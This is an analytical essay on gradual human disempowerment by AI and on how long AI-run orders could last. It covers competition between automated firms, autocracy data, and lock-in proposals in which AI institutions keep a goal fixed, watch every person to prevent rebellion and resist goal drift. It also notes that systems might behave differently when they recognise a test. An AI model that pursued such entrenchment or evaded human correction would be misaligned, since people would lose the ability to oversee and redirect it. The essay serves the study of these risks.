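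More runs help only up to a point. If a pattern survived 21 runs of 300 periods without collapsing, its chance of collapsing in any given period would be unlikely to be much above 0.05%, which implies an average life of at least about 2,000 periods. If each period represents a day, this is about five and a half years.

Even this figure holds only if the future resembles the experiment. An order among AI-run firms would also have to survive new models, new laws, wars and shortages. Repeating the same simulation cannot show how often such shocks will occur, or whether the firms would return to the same pattern afterwards.

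## What would hold such an order in place?

An order that kept people powerless for long would have to recover from many shocks. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch suggests that a process that recovers like this probably contains a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects departures from its usual course. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough.

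In Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant, the loop is that anyone who wanders off notices and hurries to catch up. In an AI-run economy, the loop would be competition. Suppose an automated steelmaker brought back human managers to approve its contracts, and they took two days over offers that rival firms answered in seconds. The steelmaker would lose orders to those rivals until it automated again or closed, and the economy would carry on much as before.

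Removing one member therefore changes very little. If a government broke up one automated company, competitors that ran the same way would take over its mines and orders. Critch adds that the easiest way to keep one person away from a restaurant is sometimes to persuade the whole group not to go. Similarly, a rule for every company would have a better chance of working, because no company would fall behind by following it.

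Control loops correct only some kinds of departure, though. A thermostat, for example, regulates temperature but not humidity. Competition penalises companies for being slow or expensive, so it works against human decision-makers only to the extent that they make a company slow or expensive. If Christiano is right that preserving human values would cost very little, competition is a weak control loop.

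Suppose companies with human decision-makers make up half of an economy and grow 4% a year, while automated companies make up the other half and grow 5%. The human-run share falls to 28% after 100 years and to less than 1% after 500. If the gap in growth rates is only a tenth of a percentage point, the human-run share is still 38% after 500 years. Automated companies would eventually make up nearly all of the economy in both cases, but with the smaller gap people would have centuries to change the rules.

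### Companies disappear, but the market continues

Stock markets show how an order can outlast its members. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They estimated that half of any group of companies disappears within about ten years, whatever the industry. At that rate, about 31 of 1,000 companies would be left after 50 years, and about one after a century. The market kept going because new companies replaced the old ones.

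The hazard rate was roughly constant, so a company that had been on the market for 40 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been there for ten.

Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of company disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for only 8%. When one company buys another, it often keeps the factories, contracts and working methods. An AI-run company could likewise disappear without people regaining control of any of its decisions.

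But sixty years is a short time, and governments enforced contracts throughout and sometimes rescued failing banks. Markets can also end, as when revolutionary governments in Russia and China stopped stock trading for decades. They relied on political and military power from outside the market, which people would find harder to use if AI also ran the police and the army.

### What selection would leave behind

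Competition also changes who is left to compete. Bostrom illustrates this with people who have copied their minds onto computers. One of them pays for a specialised module to do arithmetic, then one to put thoughts into words, and finally an "executive" module that examines the client's goals and makes decisions about the client's life. Buying each module is more efficient than doing the work oneself, so people who prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out. Modules that follow a common standard also spread, because they can work with more partners.

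Bostrom calls these people "mindless outsourcers". The result could be a very rich society with no conscious beings. In another of his scenarios, "all-work-and-no-fun", the workers remain conscious, but competition removes anyone who spends time on friendship, music or play.

A country that tried to opt out would have to accept lower output and fall behind countries that stayed in. Selection would then operate between countries instead of individuals, until the country gave up its policy or became marginal. Bostrom points out that a country that foresaw this might give up the policy in advance. Competition could therefore hold the order in place even if nobody ever saw a country try to leave and fail.

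Bostrom also suggests that less efficient intelligent agents might survive by forming alliances, whereas ecologists might expect the less efficient of two species competing for the same resources to die out. If advanced minds could prove that they were permanently committed to an alliance, some of the less efficient ones might join the winning side and be safe for good. Humans could probably get such a deal only while they still had something to offer.

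Assadi calls a world an "evolutionary future" if competition has pushed it in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a world might last indefinitely if technology eventually stopped improving. Farming societies displaced foragers, and the industrial revolution later transformed those farming societies because new technology changed which practices were advantageous. Once technology stopped improving, no later revolution would change this again, and the practices dominant at that point could remain so.

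Assadi also explains why competition can look weak today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hold back their economies. Technology changes so quickly that practices suited to one stage don't have time to spread everywhere before the next begins. If progress slowed, the most competitive practices would have time to take over.

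For this to keep humans out indefinitely, technology would have to level off at a point where human decision-makers were still a disadvantage. Competition would also have to continue, and a world government, among other things, might end it. AI could make technology level off sooner by speeding up research towards physical limits.

Even with fixed technology, the order might keep changing. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines an economy at those limits, where every agent that put a principle before profit died out long ago. He suggests that patterns in the agents' activity might begin to copy themselves and evolve, as living things do in ordinary matter. He admits that this part of the essay should have been a science fiction story. Still, it illustrates how new competitors could arise without new technology, though they would have no obvious reason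 to let humans back in.

### Rules that everyone dislikes and everyone enforces

In some social orders, breaking the rules puts a person at a disadvantage, and other members also punish both the rule-breaker and anyone who fails to join in the punishment.

The economist George Akerlof (1976) used this idea in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales* to explain how caste could survive in a market economy. Standard economic theory suggests that competition should wear caste rules away. If prejudice keeps a skilled carpenter's wages low, a builder who ignores the prejudice can hire the carpenter cheaply and earn more than other builders. In Akerlof's model, however, that builder would become an outcaste and lose customers, because anyone who dealt with an outcaste would become one too.

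People in the model obey, even if they dislike the rules, because they expect everyone else to obey. Since nobody breaks the rules, nobody has to carry out the punishment, and an observer would see no violence and nobody giving orders. *Discrimination as Focal Point* (2017) similarly argues that a free market can itself produce discrimination, and that more competition therefore does not remove it.

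AI-run firms could have a rule like this without any tradition or prejudice behind it. Suppose programmers who only want to prevent fraud write payment software that rejects any firm without a security certificate, and any firm that trades with an uncertified one. If the certificate requires a firm to answer queries within a second, a firm where people approve each deal can't get one.

Real caste systems are less orderly than Akerlof's model. Lawson and Spears (2019), in *Those Who Can't Sort, Steal*, examined a 2012 survey of rural India. They measured the strength of caste in each village by how many households said they practised untouchability, for example by not allowing Dalits, the lowest-ranking castes, into the kitchen. Villages where more households said this also reported more theft, threats and conflict. The model cannot explain this, because everyone in it follows the caste rules.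 The survey shows only a correlation, but it suggests that such an order can survive considerable open conflict.

Hoff and Pandey (2026) argue in *Caste in Stone* that caste lasts not only because people fear punishment, but also because it shapes their identities and how they interpret the world. Some people might also lose by leaving. *A Division of Laborers* estimates that if caste no longer affected which jobs people did in India, workers would be better matched to jobs, but total output would rise only slightly. In some versions of the estimate, output would fall, because caste networks would weaken and children would learn less from their parents. People who want to leave an AI-run order might also lose something by leaving if it does things they value.

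Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) takes Akerlof's logic to an extreme by imagining a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks. Citizens must kill anyone who breaks the rules, speaks against them or fails to enforce them. A citizen who would rather spare a neighbour therefore helps kill that neighbour, for fear of being killed by the others. The country has no dictator to overthrow, and removing any one enforcer would change nothing.

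*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a Nintil blog post, objects that Alexander assumes citizens are completely selfish, and that the result changes if they are slightly less selfish. The objection is fair if enough citizens are unselfish and know about one another. But if only one citizen refuses on principle, the others kill that citizen and the rules survive. Refusals help only if they change what other people expect. Resistance might also weaken over many generations. *The Axiological Treadmill* suggests that people would evolve to want the shocks, since those who refused would die. A commenter replied that evolution would stop once people found the shocks barely tolerable.

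People's expectations of one another helped keep the communist regime in Czechoslovakia in power. In Václav Havel's 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*, a greengrocer displays a political slogan he doesn't believe in, to avoid trouble. Others who see his sign are more likely to think they have to conform too. The regime lasted about four decades, then lost power within weeks in late 1989 as huge crowds joined the protests. Fear of Soviet troops had also sustained it.

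### Two games between firms

Of two orders that look the same, one might return after every reform while the other could collapse for good. Two simple games between firms show how. In both, each firm either keeps human decision-makers or automates. If all firms keep humans, each earns 9. If all automate, each earns 8, perhaps because they spend the savings outbidding one another for computing power. A firm that keeps humans while all the others automate earns 5.

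The games differ in what a firm earns if it automates while all the others keep humans:

- In the undercutting game it earns 12, because it can charge less than everyone else.
- In the partner game it earns 7, because it needs partners that trade at machine speed and cannot find any.

Suppose profits change in a straight line between these extremes. If x is the share of other firms that keep humans, a firm earns:

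- 5 + 4x if it keeps humans
- 8 + 4x if it automates in the undercutting game
- 8 − x if it automates in the partner game

| Other firms that keep humans | Firm keeps humans | Firm automates (undercutting game) | Firm automates (partner game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | 7 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 7.4 | 10.4 | 7.4 |
| 70% | 7.8 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| 100% | 9 | 12 | 7 |

In the undercutting game, a firm always earns 3 more by automating than by keeping humans. Suppose a law makes every firm keep humans for ten years. Each firm's profit rises from 8 to 9. But once the law expires, any firm can earn 12 by automating, so they all automate again and profits fall back to 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Only a lasting rule would prevent the return to automation, such as a permanent tax of more than 3 on each automated firm.

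In the partner game, firms earn the same with or without humans when 60% of firms keep them. A law that made only 50% of firms keep humans would fail, because those firms would earn 7 while the automated ones earned 7.5. At 70%, the firms with humans would earn 7.8 and the automated ones 7.3, so the remaining firms would bring people back too. After the law expired, firms would have no reason to automate again unless something pushed more than 40% of them to do so together.

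An outsider could not easily tell which of the two games the firms were playing. In both, every firm has automated and earns 8, and any firm that brought people back on its own would earn only 5. A trial with one firm would therefore give the same discouraging result in either game.

The order in the partner game is fragile, but it could last a long time. If each of 100 firms independently had a 5% chance of trying human decision-makers in any year, the chance that 60 would do so in the same year would be practically zero. Something would have to coordinate them, such as a law or a pledge that takes effect only when enough firms have signed. *Soooo.... why doesn't someone build an app for this??*, a reader's comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests looking for problems where nobody is afraid to join publicly and where acting makes sense once enough people agree. Firms in the partner game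 could meet both conditions, but citizens of Alexander's country would be killed for signing.

How automation began suggests which game applies. In the partner game, the first firm to automate would have earned 7 instead of 9, so automation probably would not have spread one firm at a time. Critch's story, where early adopters pull ahead, looks much more like the undercutting game. But the undercutting game could later turn into the partner game, because firms that had rebuilt themselves around automated partners might struggle to trade with human-run firms.

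Both games assume that the firms would be better off if they all kept humans. If they earned 10 each when they all automated, no firm would want to go back, and people who wanted to go back would have no move in the game. This second case may be more realistic if machines are better than people at most work.

### Dependence

People who get their food and income from automated firms have a reason to defend them, even if they dislike having no say, as in Critch's story of the production web. Critch also suggests that closely connected systems tend to become more connected, because fixing a problem in one often requires linking it to others. It would then be harder to shut down one part without disrupting the rest.

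People may also lose the skills to run things themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a job and firms stop training for it because they expect machines to take it over. This makes the machines more necessary, so even fewer people learn the job. If careers last 40 years and nobody new enters a profession, half its members will have retired after 20 years and all after 40. Anyone who then wanted to revive the profession would have to learn it from records or from AI.

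Lost skills could make a fragile order durable. If they reduce what a firm in the partner game earns with human decision-makers by 1, whatever the other firms do, the tipping point rises from 60% to 80%. If they reduce it by 2, there is no tipping point, because a firm would do no better with humans even if every other firm had them. A reform that would work ten years after automation might therefore fail after forty.

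People lose leverage when they depend on a system that can run without them. City dwellers have always depended on farmers, but they keep some leverage because farmers need customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that past societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they relied on people. If an AI-run economy stopped feeding people, they would have little to lose by rebelling, but they could not bring it down by refusing to work.

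### How the economy, the state and culture could reinforce one another

People who lose influence in one part of society often try to recover it through another. Workers who can no longer bargain for higher wages might vote for a party that promises to raise them, or try to change public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could close several of these routes at once. Firms that profit from automation could spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising to win favourable laws and public sympathy, which would help them earn even more. A state could also use AI to influence its citizens' beliefs, which would make it harder for them to organise.

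The effect depends on how strong this feedback is. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, on some scale. The loss weakens them in politics and culture, which costs them a further r points in the economy for every point they originally lost. Those losses have the same effect again, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total loss is

10 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 10 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, people lose 20 points in total, and if it is 0.8, they lose 50. If r is 1 or more, the losses continue until something else stops them or people have no influence left. Nobody has measured r, so mutual reinforcement could do anything from making disempowerment somewhat worse to making it complete.

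The same feedback can work in people's favour. With r at 0.5, people who regained 10 points would eventually gain 20. Something like this may have happened in the countries that became more democratic after their oil production declined. Mutual reinforcement would therefore keep people out permanently only if small gains stopped leading to larger ones, for example because an AI-run state could reverse each gain before people could build on it.

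## How long could a single agent with a fixed goal hold power?

A single agent whose goal required humans to stay powerless would exclude them deliberately, without relying on competition. But it would have to keep both its power and its goal, and human rulers have rarely kept either for long.

### How long autocracies last

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules that determine who can lead and whose interests count. A regime can therefore outlive its leader, or end while the country remains a dictatorship. Iran, for example, had one regime under two shahs and another under the clerics who took over in 1979.

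The median regime lasted 14 years. For military regimes, and for "personalist" ones in which a single dictator controls policy and appointments, the median was only eight. Figures for 1946 to 1998 show how far single-party rule outlasted both:

| Type of regime | Average length of those that had ended | Share still in power in 1998 | Share ending in a typical five-year period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 9 years | 11% | 35% |
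| Personalist | 15 years | 16% | 20% |
| Single-party | 23 years | 50% | 8% |

The average lengths understate the advantage of party rule because they leave out regimes that were still in power, including half of the single-party ones. They also exclude regimes that lasted less than three years, which is one reason the averages are higher than the medians.

Much of the difference comes from succession. A dictator has good reason to get rid of anyone able enough to be a rival, but this also removes anyone who could take over. Of 51 personalist regimes in the period, only four survived for more than a short time after the dictator died or lost power, and in three of those the successor was a son or son-in-law. A ruling party, by contrast, keeps promoting possible leaders. Its members also do better by staying in office together than by splitting, so most wait to see who wins a leadership struggle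 and then support the winner.

Monarchies also depend on one person, but they have a rule for succession. Geddes and colleagues found that about 5% of monarchs lost power each year, while only about 2% of monarchies ended. Personalist regimes ended about as often as their leaders lost power. The data included few monarchies, though, and those that had survived into the late twentieth century were probably unusually durable.

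Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, report that concentrating power in one person shortens the life of party-led regimes but lengthens that of military-led ones. They also report that the death of a dictator who held great personal power was especially likely to cause a crisis.

People often gained no influence when an autocratic regime ended. More than half of the regimes that broke down between 1946 and 2010 were followed by another autocracy. By one common measure of democracy, the median unbroken stretch of autocracy was 28 years, twice as long as the median regime.

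None of these figures comes close to permanence. If 8% of single-party regimes ended every five years indefinitely, a new one would have about one chance in 17 million of lasting 1,000 years. Anyone who expects a future ruler to last that long has to explain what would remove the causes that ended past regimes.

### What ended totalitarian states

In a 2005 Econlib summary of his work, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao died.

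Caplan thought succession was the key to lasting longer, but that it created a dilemma. A totalitarian state with freer neighbours has to let its future leaders learn from them or it will fall dangerously far behind, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan believed this happened in the Soviet Union, where party members could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

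He therefore worried most about technology that would solve the succession problem and moves towards a world government, which would have no freer neighbours. In a passage he later quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Both numbers are rough guesses, and 80,000 Hours calls its own calculation highly simplified.

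Solving succession alone might not keep a ruler in power much longer. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studied how long dictators rule, estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most other dangers would remain. Suppose a dictator has a 10% chance of being overthrown and a 3% chance of dying each year. The dictator would rule for about eight years on average, and removing the risk of death would raise that only to ten.

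### Storing a goal

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (who also wrote the paper on superorganisms) argue that AI could deal with all of these dangers together. Their report for the research organisation Forethought, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With such AI, they argue, people could build an institution that pursued almost any goal they chose for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

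The institution would begin by recording its goal in far more detail than a written constitution allows. It could store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. It could then consult that mind about each new dilemma, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about gene editing.

Several copies of the mind could then correct one another's errors. Suppose three computers store the same small piece of it, the digits 1011, and a fault changes one copy to 1001. A program compares the copies digit by digit, accepts the majority and repairs the odd one out. The vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two copies of the same digit go wrong before the next repair. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and the faults are independent, the chance of this is

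3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03% a year. With yearly repairs, the digit has a 74% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. Five copies would raise this to 99%, while a single copy would have almost no chance. A mind contains a vast number of digits and would need better protection than this, but protection is cheap. In this example, each extra pair of copies makes failure about 30 times less likely.

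Voting protects only against independent errors. A single asteroid could destroy all three computers, so the institution would have to keep copies in many distant places. Extra copies would not fix a flaw that every copy shares, just as averaging o4-mini's answers left their shared bias unchanged.

### Acting on it

The institution also needs soldiers, engineers and administrators. Finnveden and colleagues propose that AI could do all of these jobs. AI systems would not age, and the institution would no longer depend on human loyalty.

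Holding power for a long time with a fixed goal would require AI that reliably pursues the goal it is given, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could get by with solving an easier version of this problem, because it would need systems only about as capable as humans. It could also use slow and expensive methods to make them safe, because it could prevent anyone else from using faster and riskier systems.

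Even a reliable AI has to learn as it works, and what it learns might change its goal. Frequent resets to an earlier, well-tested state would limit this, as with Shulman's superorganisms. When a system needed long experience, more recently reset copies could supervise it. For example, an AI engineer might spend years on a new reactor while copies that knew much less about reactors approved or rejected each design.

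For the most important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different way, and see whether they agreed. If an argument kept changing the goals of systems exposed to it, the institution could keep its systems from encountering that argument. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

### Surviving disasters and enemies

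Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. Natural disasters would be a fairly small threat. Ord estimates that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity's prospects this century. If the risk per century stayed the same, an institution as vulnerable as humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI institution should do better, because it could not catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked out the sun.

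To prevent rebellion, the institution could assign an AI to watch every person. Finnveden and colleagues think this would use only a small part of the economy's output, and that much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. An alien civilisation could still defeat it, but Finnveden and colleagues expect any such encounter to be billions of years away.

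### What the argument leaves open

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but say little about how likely it is. It could be feasible and still unlikely, for example if almost nobody would choose to create something they could not change later. They consider their arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less sure about giving AI a goal and keeping that goal stable. They are most confident about periods of millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long without further progress.

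They also don't claim that stability would take much effort. Values might settle on their own if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying, and AI could serve any goal equally well.

They do not discuss whether an AI that had taken power from humans could create a stable institution, although this is one of the main ways a coherent controller could arise. Such an AI could copy itself exactly, which would give it one advantage over a human founder. But if it wanted more capable successors, it would have to make sure they shared its goal, which is much the same problem its own builders faced.

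### Other ways to make power last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant country could use AI to enforce a constitution. It would train an AI to understand and uphold the constitution, then build police and military machines that obey both the AI and the constitution. It would store copies of the AI in several places and sometimes reload the original to check that later versions had not changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could inspect the other's machines.

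Rulers might also become immortal. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and giving every position in the leadership, the police and the army to a copy. A future ruler could also design the population so that most citizens were AI systems built to approve of the government, which would then have no need to spy on them. People might even fix their own beliefs. A religious zealot, for example, might do this to make doubt impossible.

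Other changes would reduce the shocks that have upset past governments. Technology would stop disrupting society if it levelled off, as in Assadi's scenario. A single world power would have no foreign enemies. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, even a world with many powers might keep the same borders indefinitely. This would not require a coherent controller, because the powers could have different goals or none.

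MacAskill adds that a ruler could secure its power in stages rather than permanently at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a government could last forever depends on how the risk of failure changes from one stage to the next. If each stage is twice as long as the last but always has a 10% chance of failure, the government has a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of getting through 20, or about 10 million years. Its chance of lasting forever is zero. If the risk instead halves at each stage, starting from 10%, the government has about an 81% chance of never failing. A permanent government would therefore need to keep getting better at avoiding failure as well as preparing for longer periods.

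### Would the goal stay the same?

Copying data protects a goal only if the goal is in the data and does not change when the system learns. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and they shift with experience. Finnveden and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that AI may be similar. Error correction would not detect a goal that changed through learning, because the computers would have worked correctly. Researchers have measured goal drift in current models, which is one reason to take the objection seriously.

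The words that define a goal can also become unclear. Suppose the founders of a dynasty tell an AI to keep power in the hands of their descendants. Thousands of years later, some descendants have made digital copies of themselves, while others have replaced most of their genes. The AI has to decide who still counts as a descendant, because its original instructions do not cover these cases.

Consulting a stored copy of the original mind would help, because that copy would not have picked up new habits over the centuries. But another system would have to tell it what had happened to the dynasty, and that account could influence its answer. Comparing answers from several copies given different accounts would reveal some of this influence. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some arbitrary choices might remain.

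Complete stagnation would be the most reliable solution, because no new questions would arise in a world that never changed. But an institution that stopped all progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable. That won't happen for more than a billion years, so stagnation could still be effectively permanent for anyone living under it.

### Hanson's doubts

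In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last a very long time, but their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, yet people keep changing it, and old programs tend to stop working. Hanson also doubts that an AI's values would be a separate part that stayed the same while the rest of the system learned.

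These comparisons are only partly convincing. Nations change in part because new generations take over, and old programs usually fail because the systems around them have changed. A dominant AI could avoid both problems by keeping exact copies of itself and controlling its surroundings. But Hanson's examples show how much it would have to control, since a preserved program is of little use if the machines around it can no longer run it.

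Hanson is also sceptical that a single power would take over the world. He thinks this could plausibly happen only if a single AI very quickly became far more capable than everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Finnveden and colleagues reply in effect that no sudden takeover is necessary, because the most powerful countries could set up the institution by agreement. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to turn even a small lead into a decisive one. Neither reply shows that one power is likely to become dominant, and much of the case for extreme durability depends on one power doing so.

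Hanson points out that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in about a billion years. This is a fair objection to the claim that an agent could hold power forever, but a limit that distant would make little practical difference to people who had lost their influence.

### A very small risk, for a very long time

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. One reason to doubt lock-in is that an institution can last a very long time only if every serious risk to it is tiny. For it to last a million years on average, its yearly chances of revolt, war, accident and goal drift must add up to about one in a million. If it eliminated three of these risks but kept a 1% yearly risk of the fourth, it would last only about 100 years on average.

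Nobody could confirm such a low risk by watching the institution. Even 10,000 years without a failure would rule out only yearly risks above about 0.03%, which is 300 times the level required. The institution could learn more by testing copies of its systems in thousands of simulated crises, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest. But these tests would cover only the dangers somebody had thought to simulate, and the systems might behave differently if they recognised a test.

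The institution could be extremely stable even if nobody could prove it, and it would have advantages that no human government has had. The claim that it would last thousands of years seems much easier to defend than the claim that it would last trillions, because the shorter estimate allows for risks the founders missed.

Either lifespan would depend on someone being able to specify, preserve and enforce the goal. To reject an AI that has changed, a supervisor needs a record of the original goal and the ability to recognise a departure from it. The institution must then have enough power to correct or replace the AI. Goal-less control requires none of this, because it has no original goal to preserve.

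## Could people regain their influence?

To regain their influence, people would have to notice that they had lost it, agree on what to do, pressure the organisations that now made the decisions, and then run whatever they took back. If no AI had a coherent goal, nobody would be planning to stop them, but an automated economy could still make these steps harder.

### Would people notice?

No company or agency would need to hide people's loss of influence. Accounts and laws could stay public, and researchers could still work out how many decisions people made. But Kulveit and colleagues expect that an automated state could have less crime and better public services, so anyone who compared one year with the next might see only improvement.

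They therefore propose measuring human influence directly. Economists could track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Others could track how complex laws have become, or how much popular culture people still create. One difficulty is that nobody has an outside standard for how well an economy or a state serves people.

Some measures of human influence could also be misleading. If a manager approves 500 AI proposals in an eight-hour day, counting signatures would give 500 human decisions, even though the manager had less than a minute for each. It would be more informative to measure how often people reject proposals and whether those rejections change what happens.

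Ordinary commercial pressure could suppress warnings too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay from 2025, describes a scenario in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, and developers stop selling franker models because the models' warnings make the developers look bad. Its author doubts that this would go very far. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

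For now, people are getting plenty of warning. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reported to a general audience that researchers want preparations to begin immediately. People born after the change would probably find the loss of influence harder to notice, because they wouldn't remember a time when people had more.

### Would they resist?

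In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and portray the public as mostly passive. Jedlička thinks they leave out conflict, political mobilisation and backlash, all of which have changed how societies adopted earlier technologies.

English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI, and other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

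Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and people it has shut out. The conflict might unfold differently in the European Union, China and the United States, because their institutions differ so much. People might act before the most advanced AI arrives if they expect it to harm them, so if enough people believed a forecast of disempowerment, they could prevent it from coming true. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the technology.

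These examples are good evidence that people would openly resist the change, but weaker evidence that they would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, delaying change for decades or even fixing a society's path permanently. The Hollywood strikers had leverage because the studios still needed writers.

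*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that the most convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. If AI reliably does what its users want, the few dozen people who run the most powerful governments and AI companies could ask it whether they were about to lose control, and they would have good reason to listen to the answer. They would be few enough to make a deal and would meet often enough to punish anyone who broke it.

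The author guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than aligned AI leaving everyone powerless. Rule by a few dozen people would be a different problem from control by AIs with no coherent goal.

In the comments, a reply that appears to be from Kulveit argues that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but when its earliest predecessors were operating, in about the thirteenth century, monarchs had a large say in what was collected and could spend the proceeds. A president might sign whatever the government's AI recommended, because the AI served the institution and not the person at its head.

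Another commenter pointed out that British kings did not lose power smoothly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. This history suggests that the people at the top would fight to keep control if they saw that they were losing it, though they might not succeed.

### Pressure on the resisters

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push aside decision-makers who resist automation. Competition could weaken a political movement in the same way. If the movement's volunteers wrote every leaflet without AI, they would compete for attention with companies that used it to send each voter a different message. If the volunteers used AI to keep up, they might come to depend on the companies they opposed.

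This argument is strong when resistance has to compete every day, as when a firm insists on human managers. It is weaker against a vote or a court case, which may need to succeed only once. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, ended after the government conceded a single woman's case. A movement can also use AI to write its leaflets while people still choose its demands. But a law that made companies give up profitable automation would have to survive their lobbying year after year.

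*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that society can wait, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them solve it. Waiting is reasonable if people learn faster than they lose the means to act. But if the problem takes 20 years to become obvious and workers lose most of their bargaining power in the first 10, they will understand it well only after their best chance to act has passed.

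### Could they agree on what to do?

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that agreeing to limit the use of AI would be much harder than agreeing to pause its development. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, while almost every business, government office and household might want to use them. But an agreement does not always need everyone to join. In the partner game between firms, people could return for good once more than 60% of firms kept human decision-makers.

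Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could let people choose their future instead of having competition choose it for them:

- **A world government** could ban practices that brought an economic or military advantage but that almost nobody wanted.
- **Strong multilateral coordination** could achieve the same through agreements between independent states or other groups.
- **A strong defensive advantage** would let a community live as it liked, because more competitive rivals could not conquer it.

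Assadi's example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting places, then each moved along by one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the system themselves. Assadi's example of defence is the Andaman Islands, where foragers kept their way of life partly because farmers could not yet cross the ocean to reach them.

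Coordination between states would be harder because they might not trust each other's machines. In 2015, a programming contest asked for software that appeared to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons but secretly cheated. The winning program could confirm an object as a weapon even if it contained very little nuclear material. States might have to let rivals inspect their AI in enough detail to find such tricks, and they could refuse for fear of revealing secrets. Assadi suggests that states could also deposit large sums of money in advance, which they would lose if they broke an agreement.

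If none of the three conditions holds, Assadi argues, competition will probably shape the future. The chance of a future that almost nobody would have chosen is therefore at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He does not put numbers on these. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probabilities are 60%, 50% and 70%. The result is

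0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

or 21%. This assumes that humans do not go extinct or lose control to a power-seeking AI first. If there is a 10% chance that they do, the figure falls to 0.21 × 0.9, or about 19%.

Dismissing the possibility takes considerable confidence. If the three probabilities are equal, each has to be below about 22% for their product to fall below 1%. Each condition would then need nearly an 80% chance of arising even if the earlier ones had failed.

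The true chance could be higher than the formula gives, because a world government might exist and still do nothing about competition. But people could still have power in a future that nobody chose. For example, people ran the farms even though nobody chose the spread of farming.

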